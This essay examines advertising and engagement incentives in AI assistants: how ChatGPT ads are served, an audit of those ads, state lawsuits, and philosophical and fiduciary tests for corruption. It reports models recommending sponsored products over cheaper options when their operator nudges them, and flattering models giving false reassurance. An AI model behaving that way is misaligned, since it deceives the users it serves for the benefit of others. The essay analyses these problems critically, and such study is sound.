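Advertising money is the clearest external good an assistant's developer can pursue, because advertisers pay for customers whether or not the assistant gave those customers sound advice. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in February 2026. By October 21, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads had reached 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000.

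Suppose the person with the soggy cereal café asks ChatGPT which refrigerators last longest. One system writes the answer, and a second system, with its own models and code, looks for an ad. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how this works. The ad system turns the conversation's context into search queries and lists of numbers that represent its subject, and uses them to find ads on similar subjects. A language model then processes the chat and picks candidate ads. Filters check each one for relevance, likely engagement and compliance with policy, and an auction sets the placement and the price. The winning ad appears below the answer, but if the ad system is slow, the answer appears without an ad.

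*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes the auction as a relevance-weighted, second-price auction in which advertisers can pay per click or per thousand views. Suppose a restaurant supplier bids $2 a click with a relevance of 0.9, and a car dealer bids $3 with a relevance of 0.5. Multiplying bid by relevance gives the supplier 1.8 and the dealer 1.5, so the supplier wins. In the usual form of such an auction, it pays only enough to match the dealer's score, which is 1.5 ÷ 0.9, or about $1.67 a click. The café owner sees an ad for refrigerators rather than cars, which is better for the owner, the supplier and the company selling the ad.

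In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised that ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you", that it would label ads and keep them separate, and that it would never sell users' data to advertisers. It doesn't show ads to people it believes are under 18, or allow them near topics such as health and politics. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says that OpenAI chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, past chats and past reactions to ads, and that advertisers see only totals such as views and clicks. People can turn off personalization, and free users can refuse ads altogether in exchange for fewer messages a day.

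OpenAI first planned to put ads at the bottom of answers, but it reserved the right to add other formats and objectives. Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, thought this left a huge loophole and expected the simple sponsored links to grow into something that would make Instagram look tame. In October the company introduced a visual format, which *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) shows appearing while ChatGPT generates an image. Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, describes it as advertising in the processing time between prompts. These ads still don't change the answer, but a company that sells the time people spend waiting has slightly less reason to shorten the wait.

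### Whether the ads change the answers

Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published the first detailed audit of ChatGPT's ads in August 2026. They created 91 simulated accounts and collected 3,602 ads from more than 127,000 conversations, according to Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The ads were "clearly separated" from the answers' text, and they mostly promoted companies rather than particular products.

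This supports OpenAI's promise about labels. It doesn't test the promise about answers, because an ad can appear in the right place below a recommendation that already favors the advertiser. Testing that promise would require asking the same questions many times on accounts with and without ads, and checking whether advertisers' products came up more often on the accounts with ads.

Other experiments show what could happen without separation. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models a choice between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much, along with a mild suggestion to favor the sponsor. The marketing firm Goodie reports that 18 of the models recommended the sponsored flight in most trials, with rates of 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, about 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

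These figures show that many models will put a sponsor ahead of a traveler if the company running them merely suggests it, so the traveler depends on that company not doing so. They don't show whether OpenAI gives ChatGPT any such suggestion. A later reproduction, *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), found that a user prompt of thirty tokens, or about twenty words, defeated the sponsored recommendations in twelve models, but a traveler who doesn't suspect anything has no reason to use it.

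Selling within the answer may also make the rest of it slightly worse. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), researchers prompted models to work ads into their replies and saw scores fall by roughly 2% on certain benchmarks. That loss is small, but the benchmarks don't measure whether someone bought the wrong product. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) points to the larger danger of persuasion. It cites a meta-analysis of 121 randomized trials in which AI models were as good as people at changing attitudes and behavior, so an assistant that sells within its answers could greatly influence what users buy.

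Even if ads and answers come from completely separate systems, ads can still affect the answers. Suppose OpenAI tests two new versions of its model, and one tends to steer conversations toward things people can buy. No advertiser has asked for this, and the ad code never touches the replies, but that version will earn more from ads. If managers release it for that reason, advertising has changed the answers. OpenAI's promise to optimize answers for helpfulness would rule this out, but separating the systems can't guarantee that OpenAI keeps that promise. Its promise not to optimize for time spent doesn't help much either, since ad income also rises when people visit more often.

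So ads have given OpenAI a serious conflict of interest, but nobody has yet shown that they have corrupted ChatGPT's answers.

### Anthropic's refusal

Other developers have set different rules for where ads can appear. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* compares their published policies. Microsoft keeps paid ads separate from Copilot's replies. Google can place ads above or below AI Overviews, the summaries generated by its search engine, and in some markets inside them.

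Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of ads. The company argued that ads would be out of place in the many conversations with Claude that are private or involve concentrated work. It also argued that ads would change an assistant's incentives. If someone says he can't sleep, an assistant with no advertisers can simply look into the causes, whereas one that earns money from ads also has to consider whether there is something to sell him. Anthropic thought that even ads kept separate from the answers would give a company a reason to increase how long and how often people use its assistant, when the most helpful conversation may be a short one.

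This worry is similar to the one about release decisions, and it seems right. But the promise may not last. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* calls Anthropic's ad-free status "likely temporary". Forrester notes that Altman changed his mind about ads, and that Anthropic could also win users with an ad-free product and then reverse course. Keeping such a promise costs a company least while investors are willing to cover its losses.

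### Subscriptions and free access

A developer that refuses ads may still be tempted to keep people using its assistant, but it profits from longer subscriptions rather than more conversations. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a free user has 30 conversations a month and each brings in two cents from ads, or 60 cents in total. If closing questions and reminders raise that to 40 conversations, the developer earns 80 cents. A subscriber pays $20 a month in either case, so her ten extra conversations only add to the developer's costs. But if she was about to cancel, and her attachment to the assistant keeps her for another six months, the developer gains $120.

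A developer therefore earns more from ads when people use its assistant often, and more from subscriptions when they are reluctant to leave. If it relies on subscriptions, it has less reason to pad answers with questions and more reason to build a memory that people can't take with them. The history of ChatGPT also suggests that ads aren't the root cause, since OpenAI launched the flattering GPT-4o and set its target for daily users before it had shown any ads.

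Advertising also helps pay for free access. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) says that an ad-supported free tier helps keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion people a week. Forrester expects only 6% of them to switch to a paid tier to avoid the ads. For people who can't afford a lawyer or a therapist, a free assistant with ads may be far better than an ad-free one they can't use.

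Those people may also see the most ads. In the audit, the odds of receiving an ad fell by about 2% for every additional $1,000 in the median household income associated with an account. If that pattern holds across the income range, an account from a neighborhood where the median income is $50,000 higher would have about 36% of the odds. The researchers couldn't explain the difference, and it doesn't show that OpenAI targets poorer people. But if advertising ever started to distort the answers, poorer users would probably be harmed more.

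Providing free access can justify selling advertising space beside an answer, but not letting advertisers influence the answer itself, because someone with no other adviser most needs an honest one.

### The state suits against OpenAI

In June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), these eight states argue that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and that it abuses this trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence.

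OpenAI replied that ChatGPT has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. It also said that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that Laura Zimmerman of the watchdog group Common Sense Media questioned what such figures prove. She said ChatGPT can do a student's homework in seconds, so even 15 minutes can matter a good deal. Her objection shows that low use is no better evidence of benefit than high use.

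Making an assistant agreeable is legal, and most people want an agreeable one. To support the allegation, the states would need evidence of why OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable, and the obvious place to look is the GPT-4o launch. But they may not have to prove that the company put engagement ahead of its users, because the eight suits are based mainly on consumer protection law and may depend on whether OpenAI told the truth about its product's safety.

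The states want financial penalties and changes to how ChatGPT works. In mid-October the eight cases had just begun, and another group of 42 states, led by New York, was still investigating the company.

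## A role-based test for telling success from corruption

The states suing OpenAI could win or lose without any court deciding whether the company serves its users or merely keeps them coming back. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's view of the difference, which is that its model should hold people's interest only as "a trusted friend who cares about our wellbeing" does. People return to such a friend because the friendship does them good, not because they feel compelled to.

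That is a fair description of healthy use, but it concerns the user's reasons for returning, which can look healthy even when something has gone wrong. The person with the soggy cereal café might return to a flattering assistant all week without compulsion, because planning a launch party is fun. The fault would lie with a developer that kept rewarding flattery because it brought people back. So to find corruption, we have to ask why a developer keeps doing what it does.

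### The premises

Several philosophers supply parts of a test for this, but none of them states the whole of it, so any full version is a reconstruction. It needs three premises:

1. The role of an AI assistant has a defining good, which is helping people with their own ends, honestly and with respect for their right to decide.
2. A developer is guided by that good only if it would change a practice once the practice stopped serving the good.
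3. A practice is corrupt if the developer keeps it for an external goal, such as revenue or growth, and would keep it even at the good's expense.

On these premises, engagement is legitimate when it is a by-product of service. A developer may welcome it and plan a budget around it, but may not increase it by serving people worse.

The idea that a role has a defining good comes from Oakley and Cocking, who wrote about doctors and lawyers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' ideal of a good assistant comes closest to a defining good for assistants, though the wording above isn't theirs. The condition about changing a practice also comes from Oakley and Cocking, who place it on a regulative ideal. The account of corruption combines MacIntyre's external goods with Mitchell's view that the motive of a rule is whatever explains why it stays in force.

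The test is whether the developer would drop a practice that stopped helping people but kept bringing them back, even if no journalist had noticed. A practice can be anything the developer could drop, such as a weight in training, a feature or a habit of wording. The test assumes no journalist has noticed because a company that drops a practice only to avoid ridicule is guided by its reputation. It matters less whether the developer would keep a helpful practice that no longer brought anyone back. A developer may drop a useful feature because it costs too much to run, just as a hospital can close a clinic it can't afford without corrupting medicine.

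The premises don't require pure motives, so they apply even if nearly every product decision has several. An engineer might build a memory feature because users hate repeating themselves, while her manager approves it because it will make them less likely to cancel. Both reasons can support the feature for years, and what counts is which would prevail if they conflicted. Suppose users ask for a way to take their stored memories to a competitor. The engineer's reason favors building the export tool and the manager's favors leaving it out, so the company has to choose between them.

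A developer can also fail to be guided by its users' good without being corrupt. If it has never checked whether the memory feature helps anyone, it is careless, since it wouldn't notice when it should change course. It becomes corrupt if it would carry on after finding out that the feature doesn't help, or if it avoids finding out so that it can carry on.

### Judging a payment rule by what it does to doctors

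Nobody can observe what a company would do in circumstances that haven't arisen. Oakley faces a similar problem in his recent work on regulating doctors, and he deals with it by looking at groups. He examines the evidence of how doctors behave under a policy and infers what they are putting first. On his account, a doctor has a therapeutic relationship with a patient if a genuine commitment to the patient's interests governs her decisions. That can be true whatever her personal character, and even if a drug she prescribes fails for reasons she couldn't foresee.

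One of Oakley's cases is fee-for-service payment at the end of life, where doctors and hospitals are paid for each procedure. Suppose a dying man's family asks for another operation, which would give him a few more days but make his last days worse. His doctor thinks it is against his interests, but by agreeing she would please the family, avoid a painful conversation and earn a fee. Oakley cites a 2015 report by the US Institute of Medicine that generous fees give doctors a reason to provide intensive treatment in the final weeks of life. The fees also discourage timely referral to hospice care, because a referral reduces other providers' income.

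Oakley argues that, even if nobody intends it, the payment rule leads to overtreatment, and regular overtreatment turns the relationship into something other than a therapeutic one. Doctors who work this way then stop acting on the virtue of medical beneficence, which includes a disposition to put patients' best interests first.

A developer whose users enjoy flattery is in much the same position as this doctor, because people ask for the wrong thing and the company earns more by supplying it. A target for daily users creates the same kind of incentive as the doctor's fee. An investigator with access to OpenAI's records could count how often specialists' warnings delayed a release before and after the company set its target for daily users. A sharp fall would suggest that the target had changed what staff put first, even without evidence of what any manager was thinking.

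Overtreatment alone doesn't show that money caused it. Some doctors agree to pointless operations because they can't bear to refuse a grieving family. Oakley would say that such a doctor still fails her patient, which seems right, but the fee hasn't corrupted her. To separate the two explanations, one could compare salaried doctors with doctors paid by fee who face similar families. Similarly, if developers without growth targets released flattering models just as often, we would have to look for another cause.

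### Five practices

Heavy use can be innocent. A programmer who uses a coding assistant forty times a day can usually see within minutes whether the code runs, so she can judge the help well. *Position* accepts immediate preference as a reasonable training target for coding. Askell and colleagues consider reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, and they note that someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it.

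We can interpret her forty requests once the developer builds a version that fixes in one attempt what used to take three, so that she needs only about fifteen. If the developer releases that version, her heavy use was a by-product of the assistant helping her. If the developer charges by the request and holds the new version back, it is keeping the old one at her expense. For an apprentice who wants to learn programming, the same forty requests might be getting in the way of learning. *Position* suggests letting people choose whether a system acts as a concierge that does the job, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. An apprentice who chooses a coach should need it less each month if it is coaching well.

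A language tutor's streak counter, which shows how many days in a row someone has practiced, is harder to judge. Regular practice helps people learn, and many learners want a push. The counter resembles the candy in MacIntyre's chess example. The trouble starts when someone keeps the streak without learning much, as when a woman with a 200-day streak does the easiest exercise at two minutes to midnight. A company that put her learning first might count an evening spent talking with her Spanish neighbors, or let her take a week off without losing the streak. It could also hide the counter from a random group of learners and test everyone's Spanish after six months. If those with the counter practiced on more days but spoke no better, the company would have to decide whether the counter was meant to help people learn or to keep them coming back.

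The test can be applied to a vague goal like "learning Spanish", or a much vaguer one like "helping people with their own ends", because it only requires a judgment about whether one change makes things better or worse. A woman who wants to order dinner in Madrid and a woman who wants to read Cervantes need different exams, but naming colors at midnight does little for either. Vagueness does more damage when a company defines its goal after seeing the results, because it can then always claim to have met it. If speaking scores are flat, it can say the goal was always confidence. The company should therefore write down what would count as success before the trial starts.

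It matters what triggers an assistant's closing questions. An assistant that offers a gravy recipe only when a man roasting a chicken seems to have forgotten about gravy is responding to what he needs. If it ends every answer with an offer, even when he has only asked the time in Lisbon, the developer can hardly be keeping the habit for his sake. Suppose the developer removes the questions, finds that people are just as well off, and then restores them because the number of messages fell. If the developer would restore them even after learning that they wasted people's time, the practice is corrupt, though on a very small scale.

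A labeled ad openly serves an external goal, but that alone doesn't make it corrupt. An ad for refrigerators can appear below ChatGPT's answer to the café owner without changing it. But another of Oakley's cases, advertising prescription drugs directly to patients, shows how ads can change advice even when the adviser isn't paid. In the United States, patients see an ad, ask for the drug by name, and often get it despite the doctor's misgivings. Oakley cites two systematic reviews, one linking the ads to more prescriptions for the advertised drugs and the other linking them to less appropriate prescribing.

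The same could happen in a chat. The café owner sees the ad and asks the assistant hopefully whether that refrigerator is a good choice. An assistant that tends to agree with users may well say yes, even though the ad system had no influence on its answer. OpenAI could check for this by measuring how often ChatGPT talks people out of an advertised product that doesn't suit them.

Oakley would ban drug ads if they caused a lot of inappropriate prescribing and other measures were unlikely to fix it. If the harm were minimal and other measures looked promising, he would try to strengthen doctors' virtues instead. He leaves some combinations undecided, such as serious harm that other measures could largely cure. By this reasoning, the appropriate response to ads in ChatGPT is currently to monitor them and make the assistant less agreeable rather than ban them, since nobody has yet shown that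 the ads distort its answers.

A change made only to increase engagement can pass the test. Suppose a developer gives its assistant a warmer voice purely because testers came back more often, and the advice stays the same. The motive is commercial, but nobody is worse off, just as a dentist who buys comfortable chairs to attract patients hasn't corrupted dentistry. The verdict would change if people who heard the warm voice caught fewer of the assistant's mistakes and the developer kept it anyway. Finding that one practice isn't corrupt doesn't show that the company is guided by users' good, which would require evidence from a case where users' good conflicts with retention.

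### Three A/B results

Developers can find such conflicts in the results of A/B tests. In a hypothetical example, an assistant's users report a week later that they succeeded at 70% of the tasks they brought to it, and 40% of users return the next day. The developer tests three new versions. A chattier version raises the return rate by 5%, from 40% to 42%, and lowers task success by 2 percentage points. A brisker one lowers the return rate by 3% and raises task success by 4 points. A warmer one raises the return rate by 4% and doesn't change task success. The table assumes that the number of tasks changes in proportion to the return rate.

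| Version | Change in return | Success rate | Tasks attempted | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | None | 70% | 100 | 70.0 | 30.0 |
| Chattier | +5% | 68% | 105 | 71.4 | 33.6 |
| Brisker | −3% | 74% | 97 | 71.8 | 25.2 |
| Warmer | +4% | 70% | 104 | 72.8 | 31.2 |

Releasing the chattier version to increase return would fail the test. Its higher total of successes, 71.4 against 70, doesn't justify the release, because people attempted five more tasks to get 1.4 more successes, and failures rose by 12%. Some of the extra visits may be second attempts at tasks that went wrong the day before, in which case the worse help is itself increasing return. A free clinic can defend shorter appointments if they let it treat more sick people, but the chattier version only gets existing users to come back more often for slightly worse help.

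The brisker version is more revealing because the developer takes a 3% loss by releasing it. It produces more successes than the chattier one from fewer attempts, and it cuts failures by 16%. Releasing it would therefore be good evidence that the company bases the decision on its users' good. To justify rejecting it, the company would need a better reason than the loss itself, for instance that the loss would leave it unable to run the service. The passage about the trusted friend seems to commit Anthropic to releasing such a version, but only its release decisions could show whether it would.

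Decisions like these also let anyone with access to the records estimate a company's priorities. Let w be the number of points of task success that the company would give up for 1% more return. If it releases the chattier version, it gives up 2 points for 5%, so w is at least 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4. If it rejects the brisker one, it forgoes 4 points to avoid losing 3%, so w is at least 4 ÷ 3, or about 1.3. If it rejects the chattier version and releases the brisker one, w is at most 0.4. A few dozen such decisions could narrow the range considerably, with much less guessing about hypothetical conduct.

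We can't infer w from the release of the warmer version, because any company with any interest in return would release it, and so would one that cared only about helping people and used return to break ties. The test may not settle this case until someone finds out what the extra visits were for. The flat average could also hide a loss for some users, since it wouldn't change if success rose by 1 point for 90% of users and fell by 9 points for the other 10%.

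Flat results are likely to be common, because developers can measure return far more precisely than success. Return comes from usage logs, so with 100,000 users in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.4 points. Measuring success depends on people answering a question. If 1,000 people in each group answer, the margin is about 4 points. The chattier version's 2-point loss in success is smaller than that margin, while its 2-point gain in return is well above the margin for return. An honest team that acted only on statistically clear results would release the chattier version and keep making the same kind of mistake. To have an 80% chance of detecting the loss, it would need about 8,400 answers from each group.

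Some versions of an assistant may never reach an A/B test. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that researchers at Meta use to decide which changes to an assistant to test, since testing time is scarce. They trained a classifier to predict whether a person will return within six hours of ending a session. Each candidate model responds to the same 4,832 conversations, and a formula converts the classifier's scores into a forecast of how engagement will change over seven days. In 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, the method never forecast a clear rise when engagement clearly fell, or a clear fall when it clearly rose.

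The brisker version would probably get a poor forecast, and if staff relied on the forecast alone, they would never learn that this version helped people more. Li and colleagues already use a language model to find the points in a conversation where the next reply could most affect the user's progress. They don't give that model the candidates' replies, but a similar judge could estimate which candidate helped more, and staff could then consider that estimate alongside the original forecast.

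### Whether continued use shows value

A defender of the warmer version can say that the extra visits are evidence that it helps. People know more about their own lives than any evaluator does, and they can close the app whenever they like. If someone comes back for a year, it seems arrogant to tell her she got nothing out of it.

This argument is strong for the programmer, who sees her results quickly, can try rival tools and loses little by switching. Her continued use is probably better evidence than a survey. The argument is weaker when fewer of those conditions hold. The participant in Vecchione and colleagues' study who couldn't afford $200 for therapy had few alternatives to a chatbot, and someone who gets flattering advice about a lease may not find out for a year that it was bad.

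Usage counts also mix deliberate choices with impulsive ones. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models people who decide deliberately whether to engage but act on impulse once they have started, while an algorithm tries to maximize their engagement. In the model, what people consume during a session reveals nothing about what kind of users they are, because they didn't choose it rationally. Suppose a man opens a chat to check a train time and leaves 50 minutes later. His opening the chat is fairly good evidence that he wanted the train time, but the time he spent there afterward is much weaker evidence of what he values.

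Developers could get better evidence by asking people to choose deliberately. After three months with the warm voice, people could decide on a Monday morning whether to keep it for the next three. If most kept it, that would be stronger evidence than many late-night visits. But people can also deliberately choose something that serves them badly. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, just over half of the participants picked the sycophantic assistant over two others.

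### Measuring whether people are better off

Developers also need to know what happened to people afterwards. According to *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), the engagement measures that social media companies optimize cover users' immediate behavior and the platform's growth, but leave out users' long-term cognitive health and the welfare of non-users. An assistant's usage figures have the same gaps, and even task success leaves out the effects on other people. For example, an assistant could succeed at helping a landlord write a persuasive letter demanding money from a tenant who owes him nothing.

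*Position* proposes asking people who opt in how things turned out, days or weeks after a conversation. They could report whether they regret a decision or have made progress toward a goal, and researchers could add established questionnaires on flourishing and life satisfaction. In one of the paper's examples, a user keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Saying "They're probably just busy" once is harmless, but an assistant that says it every few days for two months can keep the user from facing the obvious. Someone rating single replies would not notice this pattern.

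General questionnaires are not sensitive enough for most product decisions, because one answer from an assistant about a lease or a rash hardly affects how satisfied someone is with life as a whole. If a new version raised life satisfaction by a Cohen's d of 0.01, a trial would need more than 150,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Specific questions, such as whether the café opened, should need far fewer respondents because the effects are likely to be larger.

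After it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That is better than relying on thumbs-up clicks, but it can also mislead. The woman who wanted to hear that her breast lump could wait is an example. Because most lumps are harmless, most women who got that false reassurance would remember it fondly six months later, while most who got the frank answer would remember a frightening week and a scan that found nothing serious. The few harmed by the delay might be too ill to answer the survey. The false reassurance could easily get the higher average rating.

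*Position* cites research on habituation as a reason to distrust momentary boosts to well-being, which may not last, but habituation can also distort later ratings. Someone who has gradually given up her friends for an assistant may rate her life about as highly as before because she has adjusted to having less. If a developer trained a system on such ratings, it might also learn to raise them without helping anyone, for example by persuading people that their bad decisions were good ones, which is an easy way to reduce regret.

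Critics of outcome measures add that follow-ups are noisy, and also intrusive because a developer that asks how the scan went has to keep a record of the lump. *Position* accepts this and proposes that follow-ups be voluntary and collect as little as possible. It replies that developers already optimize for engagement, which can also affect people's lives over the long run, and that nobody audits those effects. The reply is reasonable, but voluntary follow-ups have a weakness, because people who are doing well may be more willing to answer.

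Since every measure of well-being has flaws, it helps to know in advance how a developer will respond to bad results. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a conversational system for well-being trained on several outcomes at once. Its developers weighted signs of therapeutic progress alongside signs of the user's relationship with the system so that retention alone wouldn't earn a reward. A rise in distress or complaints would have stopped their live experiment. If a developer publishes such a rule beforehand, outsiders can check whether the developer follows it. This rule would still miss users who were hooked on the system but content with it.

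Outsiders also need to see a developer's reasons. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, which is mainly about loyalty to users, calls for independent review of training and evaluation, and for written justification whenever a developer puts engagement ahead of outcomes that matter to users. A reviewer with those documents could see whether the developer released the chattier or the brisker version, and why.

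## Loyalty to the user as an alternative test

Even with a developer's records, a reviewer may have to guess what the company would do if a practice stopped helping people. A trustee's beneficiaries don't need to make that kind of guess. If she puts a family's money into a hotel she partly owns, she has broken her duty of loyalty, whether or not she would still have chosen the hotel if it had been a bad investment. Lawyers call someone with this duty a fiduciary. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, the philosopher Benjamin Lange argues that AI developers are fiduciaries for their regular users.

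### From control to duty

Lange begins with three features of the relationship between developer and user. First, the developer decides how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it steps in, and can change any of this later. These decisions affect the user's time, judgment and mental health. Second, the user is vulnerable because she can't inspect the training or the tests. She can adjust her settings, share less or leave, but none of this protects her from choices the developer makes for reasons unrelated to her welfare. Third, she comes to rely on the developer. After months of planning her wedding with the assistant, for example, she has given it her guest list, her budget and her worries about her sister, and she expects it to keep working as it has.

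For Lange, a fiduciary duty rests on an undertaking, in which one party commits, openly or by implication, to act in another's interest, and the other reasonably relies on that commitment. Control over someone's interests isn't enough by itself, since employers have that kind of control over their staff without owing them this duty. He thinks developers make such a commitment by designing assistants that express attentiveness and concern and invite people to depend on them.

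The undertaking is stronger when a developer builds a system for companionship or sensitive advice, invites people to disclose a lot, and expects them to use it for a long time. Once the undertaking is strong enough to pass a certain threshold, the developer owes the user four duties. These demand more of the developer of a companion app than of the developer of a productivity tool. Loyalty forbids putting the developer's interests, or a third party's, ahead of the user's. Care requires competent judgment, including finding out what a competent developer would need to know. Good faith limits the purposes for which the developer may change the product. Candor requires telling users the facts they need to protect themselves, at the start and when something important changes.

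### Whether design amounts to a promise

The argument depends most on the undertaking, since without it the developer is merely a powerful supplier. People can commit themselves by conduct. If a man in a white coat asks about a patient's symptoms and recommends a drug, he can't later use a form to deny that he was giving medical advice. Lange notes that fiduciary law typically recognizes such undertakings even when a contract disclaims them. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, also argues that companies take on duties when they design human-like advisers. He answers the objection that a tool can't owe anyone loyalty by arguing that the duty can fall on the companies that design and deploy it.

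But a friendly manner is weak evidence of an undertaking to be loyal. A shopkeeper may remember her regular customers and ask after their children, and nobody concludes that she must send them to a cheaper shop. Her customers know she is selling something, whereas an assistant asked whether to sign a lease or see a doctor answers as if only the user's interests counted. The premise is therefore convincing when people want advice on serious matters, but much less so when they want to convert ounces to grams.

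The friendliness may also be an accident of training, and a developer can't commit to something it hasn't noticed. But a developer that knows how its model talks and releases it anyway has adopted that manner. Developers' public statements are better evidence because they are deliberate. When OpenAI describes its models as helping people pursue what matters to them, it comes close to making an express promise.

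A chatbot company still has a duty to be loyal to users who suspect it just wants more engagement, even though their suspicion might seem to make relying on its promises unreasonable. If suspicion canceled the duty, a company could escape it by making users distrust it. Similarly, a patient who suspects her doctor of padding the bill still has to rely on his diagnosis, and he still owes her an honest one.

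A duty of loyalty could also rest on something other than an implied promise. The privacy scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, writing on Oxford Law Blogs (2020), base it on the trust people show when they expose their data and online experiences to a company, and limit it to the extent of that exposure. A legislature could also impose the duty, and Tuch (2021) points out in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* that nobody would then need to show that developers resemble doctors. Public Citizen's tracker of state bills, *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, lists a "Duty of Loyalty" bill that North Carolina legislators introduced in 2025. According to Erickson, fiduciary duty doesn't currently extend to conversational AI, so Lange's claim is about what developers owe morally.

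### Three kinds of metric

Lange sorts the metrics a developer might optimize by whose interests they track. Some track benefit to the user, such as whether a programmer's code ran. Optimizing for these metrics creates no conflict, because loyalty to the user requires it.

Satisfaction scores are an imperfect proxy for the user's interests. Relying on them is at first a problem of competence, which falls under the duty of care. It becomes disloyal if the developer knows how the proxy fails and doesn't correct it because doing so would reduce engagement.

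Engagement metrics tied to retention or revenue are the real conflict of interest, because they link the developer's judgment about the product to something it wants for itself. OpenAI treats users returning daily as a sign that the product is useful. But the company also wants them to return for its own gain, which makes it a poor judge of when daily use stops reflecting benefit to users.

Under this scheme, OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings in the April 2025 update looks like a failure of care. If the New York Times account is right, OpenAI chose the version called HH because testers came back more often, which was a conflict of interest. Meta's heart emojis are harder to classify, because they look like a measure of satisfaction but the researchers also valued them as a predictor of continued use. A reviewer therefore can't classify a metric by its name alone and would have to ask why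 the developer chose it.

### Why a sound decision can still be a breach

Suppose the trustee's hotel earns 8% a year and the family is delighted. In Lange's version of the example, a trustee who invests in a venture she profits from is in breach even if the venture succeeds. She did wrong by making the decision under a conflict of interest, and a good result doesn't change that.

There are good reasons for this, though it seems harsh. The family can't see the investments she passed over, one of which might have earned 10%. Even she may not know how much her own stake swayed her. If the family could complain only after a loss, the money would already be gone, and they would have to prove what she was thinking.

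Users are in a similar position because they never see the versions of an assistant that a developer rejected. Fixing one bad version doesn't end the conflict either. A developer that removes flattery after complaints still wants people to return and still controls the training, so it will make its next decision under the same pressure.

Taken literally, the example would put every commercial developer permanently in breach, because they all want to keep their users. But Lange allows developers to run profitable businesses and have an interest in engagement, as long as they don't subordinate users' interests to it. This is hard to reconcile with the example, where the trustee is in breach even though the family did well. The best reading is probably that wanting users to stay creates the conflict, and a developer commits the breach by making product decisions without protection from that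 conflict.

### Eliminate, neutralize or cease

A fiduciary must eliminate a conflict of interest if she can, as the trustee could by selling her share of the hotel before investing. If she can't, she must keep the conflict from influencing her judgment. If that fails, she must stop the conflicted activity.

A developer could take return rates out of its reward signals and release decisions, but it would find it harder to stop wanting people to return, because its revenue depends on them. Erickson accepts this, and says that a fiduciary approach would subordinate engagement to the user's best interests without eliminating it as a goal. Such an approach would therefore mostly have to neutralize the conflict between the developer's interests and the user's.

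Lange thinks this is harder for AI than for financial advice. A financial adviser's commission is separate from her advice, so her firm can pay her a salary instead and she will still know just as much about bonds. When a developer trains a model on return visits, the tendency to say whatever brings people back gets mixed in with the abilities that make the model useful, and the two are hard to separate with current methods. A company that drops its growth targets could therefore still be running a model it trained under them.

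An earlier proposal, *AI loyalty* (2020), suggested that an AI system could be more loyal than a human fiduciary, since it presumably has no salary or pride to protect. Lange's point shows why this isn't enough, because a model with no interests of its own can still serve its developer's.

Lange's argument fits some products better than others. It fits the early Chai chatbots, whose developers selected replies by the predicted chance that a user would keep talking. It fits less well if a developer trained several candidate models for helpfulness and used return rates only to choose among them, because the developer could choose again without those figures. Lange says the engagement metric is also the optimization target in commercial assistants, but the public evidence on general-purpose assistants concerns release decisions and users' preferences more than direct training on retention.

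He proposes four measures, all meant to neutralize the conflict. They would change how a release like HH happens:

- **Separate teams.** The people who answer for daily use could still fix crashes or simplify sign-up. They couldn't set reward weights, design evaluations or decide when the assistant should intervene in a conversation. An all-staff target for daily users, like OpenAI's in October 2025, would undermine this separation.
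- **Independent review.** Before release, reviewers without a stake in growth would compare the candidates by how well they serve users.
- **An audit trail.** The company would record which results decided the matter. Warnings like those in the Model Behavior team's Slack channel would then sit beside the A/B results, where a regulator could later read both.
- **Accountable governance.** An identifiable person would answer for the decision, so nobody could attribute it to "the metrics".

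These measures would have made the HH launch harder to approve and much easier to investigate. They wouldn't remove the pressure at the top, since one chief executive would still oversee both teams. Lange warns that companies might adopt such measures to claim compliance while leaving the conflict intact. If the conflict can't be neutralized, he says, the conflicted activity must stop. Since he accepts commercial interest in engagement, this presumably means that the developer must stop tuning the assistant for retention but need not shut it down.

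### The dispute over information fiduciaries

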